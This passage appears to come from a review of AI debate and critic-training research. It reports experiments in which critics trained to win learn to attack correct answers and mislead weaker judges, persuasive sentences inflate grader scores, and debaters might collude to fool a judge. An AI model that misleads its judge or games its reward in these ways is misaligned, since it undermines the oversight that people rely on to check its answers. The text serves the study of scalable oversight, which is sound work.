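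One possible cause, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the judge's votes are too noisy for the critic to learn from. Another is that the judge is too reluctant to change its first opinion. The rules also make the critic's job harder, because the judge evaluates only the final answer, and a solution with a flawed step can still end with the right number. To be sure the answer is right, the judge has to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

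In some DeepMind runs, the critic stayed fixed while the actor trained. These runs did no better than runs without a critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train alongside the actor. But in *debate with self play best of n optimization*, an ordinary critic worked about as well as a strengthened one. An actor in training can learn which mistakes a fixed critic overlooks, but it learns nothing when its solutions are only selected among. That would explain the difference, though the fixed-critic runs were only preliminary.

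In the same project, Kenton and colleagues matched saved versions of the actor and critic against slightly earlier and later opponents. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training, but its gains were inconsistent after that. A sharper test would freeze the critic after that first quarter to see whether the actor needs an opponent that keeps adapting or only one that has learned to attack.

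### Why the two experiments differ

| | MATS | DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor and critic | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder levels of MATH | Similar to a more difficult competition |
| Longest critique | 768 tokens, or over 500 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or actor when there is a rebuttal |
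| Measure of the judge | Share of correct verdicts | Matthews correlation |
| Effect of training on the judge | Rejects more right answers | Stays stable for much longer than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of MATH before training, and they think this is why the MATS researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. When problems are easy, an honest critic has few errors to point out. If 95% of answers are right, a critic facing a perfect judge earns an average reward of only 0.05, so almost any further reward has to come from attacking right answers. Their explanation is plausible, but neither team varied the difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

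The incentives and the critic's last word, which the MATS researchers blame, can't explain the difference alone. In DeepMind's two-turn debates, the critic also gained from every rejection and spoke last. These features probably do create the pressure to mislead, since the DeepMind critics stopped conceding too. The weakened judge also benefited from a rebuttal, which fits the idea that speaking last is an advantage.

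The evidence for the word limit is better, because removing it at DeepMind made the critic dominant in that project too. The MATS critics could write several times as much as the DeepMind critics. Differences between the judges probably matter as well. The stronger judge at MATS resisted spurious critiques for longer, and weakening the judge at DeepMind made it less reliable. An obvious next experiment is to repeat the MATS runs with critiques of at most 100 words.

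The measures may also exaggerate the difference between the results. As the invented judges showed, a judge's accuracy can fall very low while its verdicts remain informative. The MATS judge's coefficient may therefore have fallen less than its accuracy did, though the growing number of false rejections is a failure by either measure.

Both experiments use mathematics problems with a single checkable answer, and in both the critic begins as an ordinary model that tries to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can. Models that already shared an aim of their own could cooperate to fool the judge.

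### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

The critic attacks a whole solution in the DeepMind and MATS experiments, but in prover-estimator debate it gives a probability for each subclaim in the actor's argument. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full attempt to train language models on this protocol.

The debates used questions from QuALITY. Each began with the claim that a particular option was the right answer, and the critic could read the story. When a debate reached a simple enough subclaim, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, checked it several times and ruled by majority.

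The critic trained after every batch of debates to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). A critic that always assigns a probability of 50% scores 0.25. The actor trained after every fifth batch. It was rewarded for finding subclaims on which the critic's probability was wrong and for reaching correct final answers.

Neither the actor nor the critic clearly learned anything. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the critic's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The actor's behaviour barely changed from where it started, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed the same pattern. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic gave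 each a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty in theory don't necessarily produce it when models learn by small adjustments. They regard the failure as structural and not just a result of using small models, but their evidence can't establish this. The actor hardly changed in response to the incentives, so the experiment provides little evidence of where those incentives would lead. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and unreliable rulings among the limitations. Computing power was also a serious constraint, as the largest model needed four days for 120 rounds of training.

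The training also departed from the theory, in which the critic loses exactly what the actor gains. Instead, the critic learned from a stronger model's rulings on the subclaims, and such rulings would not be available for questions beyond the ability of any trusted judge. The experiment did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it did not test whether the protocol can handle them, which is what it was designed to do. Guan and Hou recommend training the two models together again only after making sure that the rulings are consistent and that the critic can learn accurate probabilities from a cleaned-up set of subclaims.

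## Actor-critic teams in which the first model revises its answer

A critic rewarded for winning the debate learns to attack correct answers. ACC-Collab's advisory design removes that incentive by rewarding the critic for the accuracy of the team's final answer. This design has no judge, and the actor decides whether to change its answer.

The actor may still abandon a right answer. Like false rejections in judged debate, this lowers the team's accuracy most when the actor is usually right. Final accuracy alone doesn't show how many right answers the actor abandoned, so the most informative studies count wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes separately.

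### Rejection without reasons

*Actor-Critic Network for Q&A in an Adversarial Environment* (Sadeghian, 2022) describes an early team of this kind for reading comprehension. The actor marked words in a passage as its answer to a question. Each passage contained a planted sentence meant to mislead the actor. The critic, a classifier built on the language model BERT, estimated whether the marked words fitted the text just before them, without access to the question. If the estimate fell below 0.3, the actor had to use its next-best start and end points for the answer.

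The best critic raised the actor's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 47.98 to 49.02, but exact matches fell from 38.11% to 38.05%. In one example, the question was what Philo wrongly assumed air became. The actor first chose words from a planted sentence about Farnsworth, and the critic correctly rejected them. The actor's second choice ended just before the correct answer, "fire". A rejection without an explanation helps only if the actor has a good second choice, which is a reason to have the critic explain what is wrong.

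### How ACC-Collab trains the two models

Estornell and colleagues first called their method ACC-Debate and published it as ACC-Collab at the ICLR conference in 2025. Only the actor's last answer counts, which makes it hard to tell which of the earlier messages were useful. The method scores each message z by the chance that the discussion ends well from there:

r(z) = probability that the actor's final answer is right, given the question and z

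Training works as follows.

1. The two models discuss a question whose answer the researchers know.
2. At each turn after the opening round, the researchers also generate two steered versions of the message. The prompt for one names the right answer as the target, and the prompt for the other names a wrong answer.
3. To estimate r for each version, they simulate one more round several times and take the share of simulations in which the actor is right.
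4. If the version steered towards the right answer beats the natural one by at least a threshold ε, they save the pair with the steered version marked as better. If the natural version beats the one steered away by at least ε, they save that pair with the natural version marked as better. They discard everything else.
5. They train the critic on its pairs by direct preference optimisation, then train the actor to respond to the new critic.

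Suppose a natural reply leads to the right answer 40% of the time and a reply steered toward that answer does so 70% of the time. The difference is 0.3, so the researchers keep the pair if ε is at most 0.3. If a reply steered away from the right answer still leads to it 35% of the time, the difference from the natural reply is 0.05, and almost any useful threshold would exclude that pair. These estimates are noisy when there are few simulations. With ten simulations for each reply, the standard error of the 0.3 difference would be about 0.21, so some pairs would pass by chance.

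The critic therefore learns partly from comments written by a model that had been told the answer. It can learn from them how readily to disagree and how much detail to give, but in use it isn't told the answer and has to work out whether the actor is wrong.

### What the trained critic adds

Estornell and colleagues compared their teams with six baselines. In the first two, untrained copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own; one baseline used two copies and the other used four. A third gave the copies different personas. The other three involved training: ordinary fine-tuning; DebateTune, which trains models to argue well; and DebateGPT, which fine-tunes a model on data from debates. DebateGPT was the strongest baseline in 10 of the 15 combinations below. BBH is BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of about 5,000 difficult questions. All figures are percentages of final answers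 that were correct.

| Model and task | Four untrained copies | Best of the six baselines | Only critic trained | Only actor trained | Both trained | Both trained twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 81.1 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, MMLU | 63.5 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, BBH | 51.4 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 57.4 |
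| Llama-3 8B, SciQ | 92.3 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, ARC | 87.4 | 87.9 | 86.6 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 79.8 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 56.2 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 67.2 |
| Mistral 7B, BBH | 46.2 | 48.0 | 51.8 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| Mistral 7B, SciQ | 85.6 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC | 82.3 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
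| Gemma-2 2B, BoolQ | 75.9 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MMLU | 57.8 | 58.2 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B, BBH | 44.9 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B, SciQ | 90.3 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, ARC | 84.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

One pass of training beat the best baseline in 13 of the 15 rows, though by less than half a point in three of them. The gains were largest on BoolQ and BBH. On MMLU, training lowered the Gemma team's accuracy by about seven points. A second pass lowered accuracy in six rows, so the researchers set some questions aside to decide whether to continue training.

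The two columns with one trained model are the most relevant to how much criticism helps. If the actor is already trained, replacing an untrained critic with a trained one adds an average of 0.5 points (0.5 for Llama, 1.3 for Mistral and −0.2 for Gemma). If the critic is already trained, training the actor adds 1.4 points. The actor's training therefore accounts for more of the team's success, and some of that success does not come from criticism. On BoolQ, the trained actor's first answer, which it gives before the critic writes anything, was more accurate than those of the baselines.

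The trained critic appears more useful when the actor is untrained. An untrained actor with a trained critic scored 2.3 points higher on average than four untrained copies exchanging answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the critic, because the two setups also differ in structure and the table has no row for an untrained actor with an untrained critic. With Mistral, training only the critic worked better than training only the actor on MMLU, BBH and ARC. The critic's value seems to depend on how much the actor still has to learn about the task.

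Estornell and colleagues found that untrained critics agreed with the actor too readily to change its answer, while trained critics disagreed more often and in more detail. They trained and tested each team on questions from the same set, and the largest model had eight billion parameters.

### Critics trained while the actor stays fixed

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the critic's effect more cleanly by training the critic but not the actor. Their method, CTRL, is for programming problems. The critic reads a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The actor then revises the program, and the critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. In the main experiment, both models started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

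The results below are for CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last column shows what share of the programs that were right at first (7.88% of the total) became wrong after revision.

| Critic | Final accuracy | Wrong to right, share of all | Right to wrong, share of all | Share of right programs spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 23% |
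| Trained to imitate good critiques | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 38% |
| Then trained by reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11% |
| The same, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% | 11% |
| Untrained, but shown the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% | 0% |

After feedback from the untrained critic, the actor broke nearly a quarter of its correct programs, but this is hard to see in the final accuracy because so few programs were correct to begin with. Training the critic by imitation increased the damage, even though it made the critic better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones (macro-F1 rose from 61.2 to 68.6). Reinforcement learning then greatly reduced the damage while hardly changing that ability (macro-F1 was 69.1). Two critics that classify programs about equally well can therefore have very different effects on the actor, presumably because their written feedback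 differs. The last row shows the value of better evidence, since a critic that could read the test results reached the same accuracy without training.

The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger actor that was not used in the critic's training. GPT-4o's accuracy on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one critique and 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, however, one critique from the untrained critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.3% to 35.4%, while one from the trained critic raised it only to 33.4%.

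Before training any critic, Xie and colleagues paired models of different sizes and concluded that a critic less capable than the actor usually hurts performance. Their results give little support for this. Of the three pairings with a smaller critic, one lost 9% of its accuracy, one stayed the same and one gained 30%. Each percentage seems to be based on only about ten solved problems.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, looked at why rewarding a critic only through the actor's revision can go wrong. In tests on grade-school mathematics, they tried three rewards:

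- 1 if the revised answer is right.
- The change in correctness, so 1 for a correction, −1 for a spoiled answer and 0 otherwise.
- 1 for a correction, 0.2 for an answer that stays right and 0 otherwise.

The first two rewards made critics too conservative, so they protected right answers but didn't get many wrong ones corrected. These rewards had similar effects because the difference between them depends only on whether the first answer was right, which the critic can't influence. The third reward made critics too aggressive. Suppose demanding revisions would correct one wrong answer and spoil four right ones. The critic would gain 1 for the correction and lose 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 for the spoiled answers, so it does best by demanding the revisions, although the team ends up with three fewer right answers.

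With all three rewards, critics became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore divided training into two stages. The first rewards the critic for correctly classifying the answer. The second rewards it when the revised answer is right, with a smaller reward for still classifying correctly.

With a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, the actor scored 36.9% alone, 44.2% with a critic trained by imitation, 46.1% with CTRL's method and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The imitation critic classified 66.5% of answers correctly, and the two-stage critic 82.8%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the imitation critic lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, while the two-stage critic raised it to 56.7%. Leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy by 1.0 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA.

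These results support the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic has to be good at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the actor to follow critiques faithfully, so the critic's judgement matters more than it would to a sceptical reader.

### Training the actor to hold its ground

The opposite approach is to train the actor to respond better to criticism. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how models react when a user challenges, questions or supports their answer to a science question. The user's remarks were fixed templates with no information about the answer. Even Qwen3-max, which is much larger than the models trained in the paper, became less accurate on biomedical questions, falling from 51.2% to 48.8%, because it abandoned about 14% of its right answers and corrected a smaller number of wrong ones.

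ReCrit gives a reward of 1 when the model corrects a wrong answer, −1 when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, 0.6 when a right answer stays right and −0.1 when a wrong answer stays wrong. A model could in principle get a higher reward by answering wrongly at first and then correcting itself, but the training acts on the second answer, which limits the risk. The table shows averages over chemistry, biomedical and earth-science questions for a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model.

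| Training | First answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Second answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.3% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for a right final answer | 44.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| ReCrit's reward | 46.1% | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 46.6% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| With a further model to settle the final answer | 46.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

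Rewarding only the final answer increased both wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes, which cancelled out. ReCrit's reward separated the two. In the last row, another model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points but nearly tripled the rate of right-to-wrong changes. In the headline results, which include this step, a smaller ReCrit model changed 29% of its right answers on biomedical questions to wrong ones, compared with 5% before training, but overall accuracy rose from 23.8% to 35.5%.

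The templates only prompted the model to think again, so it made the corrections without seeing any substantive objection. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to a critic may therefore come from the second attempt. Measuring how much the content of a critic's objections contributes would require comparing them with a challenge that gives no reason, such as "are you sure?"

### Changes of mind among copies

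In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) tracked how answers changed when several models, each both actor and critic, answered, criticised each other and revised. With an earlier debate prompt, models often copied another model's confident but wrong answer. A new prompt allowed a model to change its answer only if it added a new step of reasoning. This cut the average rate of such copying on hard arithmetic problems from 0.28 to 0.13.

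These are some results with the new prompt on the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge. The counts seem to include every model's changes, so a question can count more than once.

| Team of Qwen2.5 models | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Team accuracy | Best member alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of 0.5B | 253 | 265 | 39.5% | 38.0% |
| Three of 0.5B | 535 | 484 | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Two of 1.5B | 115 | 249 | 70.9% | 69.2% |
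| Three of 1.5B | 206 | 454 | 72.5% | 69.2% |
| One of 0.5B and one of 1.5B | 193 | 401 | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Two of 7B | 29 | 46 | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| Two of 7B, no randomness | 0 | 0 | 91.2% | 87.2% |

The smallest models were about as likely to change each other's answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and adding a third copy made the results worse. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters corrected more answers than they spoiled, but that doesn't guarantee a better team. The mixed pair made twice as many corrections as mistakes and still scored 11 points below its stronger member, presumably because many of the corrections only gave the weaker model answers that the stronger one would have got right anyway.

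The last row casts doubt on the size of the gains. Without randomness, two identical models always agree, so there was no debate. They still scored four points higher than the model alone, and almost as high as the pair that did debate. Most of the apparent gain must come from something other than debate, such as a different prompt.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, tried to reward critics specifically for succeeding where the answering models fail. Three small models answer a mathematics problem, and three critics read their answers and write their own. The main part of a critic's training signal is

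2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0, minus the share of answering models that are right)

If none of the three is right, a critic that finds the right answer scores 2. If all three are right, it scores 0 for agreeing and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. A smaller term rewards short answers.

The trained models averaged 41.9% accuracy on five sets of problems, compared with 39.9% for untrained copies in the same roles. Trained critics corrected the answering models at a rate of 19.6%, compared with 18.5% for untrained critics. When Pulici and colleagues replaced the special training signal with the usual one, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.095). Theory would predict a weak effect. The special signal subtracts the share of answering models that were right, and because the critic can't change that share, the best response to each problem stays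 the same. The subtraction can make learning steadier, but it gives the critic no new reason to disagree.

Pulici and colleagues don't report how often the critics turned right answers into wrong ones. The rate was probably substantial, because the critics were only 5.2 points more accurate than the answering models despite all their corrections. The researchers also didn't compare the team with a simple vote among answers that used the same amount of computation, about 34,000 tokens per question.

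### From a revising actor to a weaker judge

In ACC-Collab, Critique-RL and CTRL's main experiment, the actor and critic started from the same model, so the actor could check an objection about as well as the critic could. When GPT-4o read the critiques, it was stronger than the critic. A weak judge is less capable than the critic, and judges, like actors, sometimes accept wrong objections, so we can't tell from these results how well such a judge would do with the same critiques.

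The training also relied on correct answers, or on tests that stood in for them, which made honest, useful criticism the best strategy. On questions that nobody can answer reliably, the reward would have to come from a fallible judge. Srivastava and colleagues trained a single model without correct answers, using the answers that its debating copies agreed on instead. This raised accuracy on the hard arithmetic problems by about nine points on average across six models. However, rewarding agreement also rewards mistakes that the copies share, and a critic trained this way would get no reward for exposing them.

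The rate of spoiled answers is still informative for judged debate because it resembles a judge's rate of false rejections. In both cases, an objection turns a reader against a right answer. CTRL's untrained critic spoiled 23% of right programs, although it had no incentive to mislead. A critic can therefore cause false rejections just by being wrong, and changing its incentives would not prevent them.

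## Human and model judges faced with true and false arguments

Most debate experiments compare the judge's verdicts with a separate judge-alone baseline. Carro and colleagues instead asked every judge for a verdict immediately before and after the arguments, so they could count how many judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and how many did the reverse. Their study covers 507 human verdicts and more than 75,000 model verdicts.

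### A hundred disputes about little-known technologies

The disputes cover ten technologies and discoveries, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes, with ten pairs of claims on each. One true claim is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative is that the government funded early research into such flights and gave up because they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds. In consultancy, it argued for one claim, and the judge could ask questions.

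In the supersonic debate, the honest side mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who remembered Concorde could settle this at once, but other judges had to guess which debater was inventing facts. They had no verified quotations, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

Each person judged one dispute. The researchers also asked about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and aimed for similar numbers of people with true and false beliefs about it.

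| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average confidence (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – | 53 → 57 |

Debate significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.028), while consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate. After talking to a consultant, 44% of the people who had been right changed their answer, and so did 41% of those who had been wrong. This is roughly what would happen if they followed a consultant who was equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer. After a debate, 11% of those who had been right changed their answer, compared with 35% of those who had been wrong.

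The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group started well below 50% by chance, and people who guess twice will drift back towards 50% without learning anything. With only 92 people, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, or than the consultancy group's 48.8%. Two other groups in the study also judged debates before discussing them. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people correcting a wrong answer and 25 abandoning a right one. That imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the evidence better supports a gain of about ten points.

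In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one. People with a false belief had more room to improve, and most of them were still wrong afterwards.

The last row of the table gives accuracy on other questions about the same topic, to test whether a change of mind carries over. After the supersonic debate, for instance, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues think the benefit carries over, because accuracy was nearly the same as on the debated question. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, and the accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

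The researchers wrote the claims themselves, and no subject experts checked them. A well-informed person could reasonably dispute one general belief they count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs.

Rahman and colleagues had already studied prior beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They also divided human and model judges into groups with mainstream and sceptical beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy in that study too, though people started out more accurate and gained less from it. People are likely to hold firmer views on COVID-19 than on mirror molecules, so the two studies suggest that debate can help with both strong and weak beliefs. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which kind is easier to correct.

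### Model judges that already know the answer

The model judges started with a large advantage because their training data probably contained the facts in dispute. This table shows their results when the researchers did not tell them what to believe. The last column gives the change in the number of wrong verdicts.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p-value | Change in errors |
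| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (all 324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | < 0.001 | −20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 | +43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 | +90% |

A judge that starts at 93% can gain at most seven percentage points. GPT-5.2's gain was only about half as large as people's in percentage points, but it was larger as a share of errors removed. The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, which describes Gemma well but not GPT-5.2. Comparing the share of errors removed is still not fair, because many of the people's wrong answers were presumably guesses, whereas a model that knows most of the facts probably errs on the claims where the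 false version is most convincing.

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), so the decline was not specific to debate.

To lower the models' starting accuracy, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a true or a false general belief. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right claim 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% without the instruction, so it was probably playing a role. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. The results may therefore measure how readily each model drops a role, which is different from a person discovering a mistake.

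### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several people judge better than one. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after.

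Under majority voting, both gains are 19.4 points, compared with 13 when the same people are scored individually. Voting magnifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong, which exaggerates the improvement. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would score 65% by voting, so the final scores are about what we would expect from simple arithmetic.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. When groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

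Requiring panels of model judges to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0% for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The loss came from panels in which two of the three judges had been given the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When members could disagree, a lone judge with the true belief gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief gave up a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In the mixed panels of seven, where discussion had raised accuracy, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

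### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

People can score well with a model's help without evaluating what it says. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model did better on MMLU and QuALITY than the people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

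Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the others, for an accuracy of 70%. If the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, this strategy raises the person's accuracy to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%. That is higher than the person or the model achieves alone, but on questions the person can't answer, the team is only as accurate as the model, because the person never catches the model's errors there.

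The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even if people examined the model's claims carefully. The pattern also did not appear on QuALITY, where people had to search the story to know the answers.

The team's own experiments support the concern more directly. In the first, 192 people answered two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who chatted with it scored 69%. Those who also read one argument for each option scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

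In the main experiment, each of 106 people answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%, so both would have scored slightly higher by accepting every answer.

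On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's research questions about its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In actor-critic debate, the judge also sees the actor's answer first and may know that the actor is usually right. A critic could help by finding the kind of contradicting evidence that participants in Recchia and colleagues' study missed. But the study didn't include a debate with several turns, so its results don't show whether a critic would overcome the bias toward accepting the actor's answer.

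### The same objection in a different form

A judge's response to an objection also depends on how the objection is presented. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight language models multiple-choice questions and found cases where another model disagreed with the first model's answer. They then showed the first model the other answer, either as a user's reply in the same conversation or side by side with the original answer for the model to judge. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever one was wrong, the other answer was right.

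| How the challenge arrived | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side by side, both with reasoning | 31% | 56% | 25 points |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| User's reply asking if the model is sure and suggesting another answer | 43% | 65% | 22 points |
| User's reply stating flatly what the answer should be | 76% | 93% | 17 points |

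All eight models except GPT-4o mini accepted the fully reasoned challenge more often when it came from a user. An assertion with no reasoning was the most persuasive challenge. In these conditions the models dropped more right answers but also corrected more wrong ones, so the differences in the last column are much smaller than those in the other two.

Here too, the balance would be worse with a more accurate actor. If a share q of the disputed answers is right, the side-by-side format improves accuracy only when

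(1 − q) × 56 > q × 31

so q must be below about 64%. For the flat assertion, the limit is 55%. A critic that objects to everything would easily exceed these limits when most of the actor's answers are right.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested in *Can You Trick the Grader?* whether irrelevant remarks can influence a judge even in mathematics. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six question sets, then added sentences designed to persuade. Some flattered the judge or mentioned an expert's approval, and others said the solution used reasoning the judge had supported before. Fourteen language models scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

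In the detailed results for four judges, the appeal to past judgements raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. An appeal to the effort behind the solution raised it in 23, but an appeal to pity did so in only 7. The largest single increase was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two kinds of appeal raised one judge's scores by up to 10.6%.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable to persuasion, but GPT-4o gave lower scores in 28 of its 42 combinations. The paper's average increases also leave out the cases where persuasion failed. Most of the effects are small, and a bigger problem may be that several judges gave wrong solutions about 3.5 out of 5 even without a persuasive sentence.

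An ordinary explanation can have a larger effect than these tricks. In Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 14 models that can read images judged answers to questions about medical scans, charts and other pictures. Only the explanations attached to the answers changed.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
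| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. To separate a judge's leniency from its skill, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let u be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, s the share of right answers it rejects, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

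skill: d′ = z(u) − z(s)

strictness: c = ½[z(u) + z(s)]

Based on the average rates in the table, adding a plain justification raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became more lenient without clearly getting better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Knowing the answer only partly protected them from persuasive arguments. On a set of easy questions, which judges answered with 93% accuracy on their own, such arguments lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

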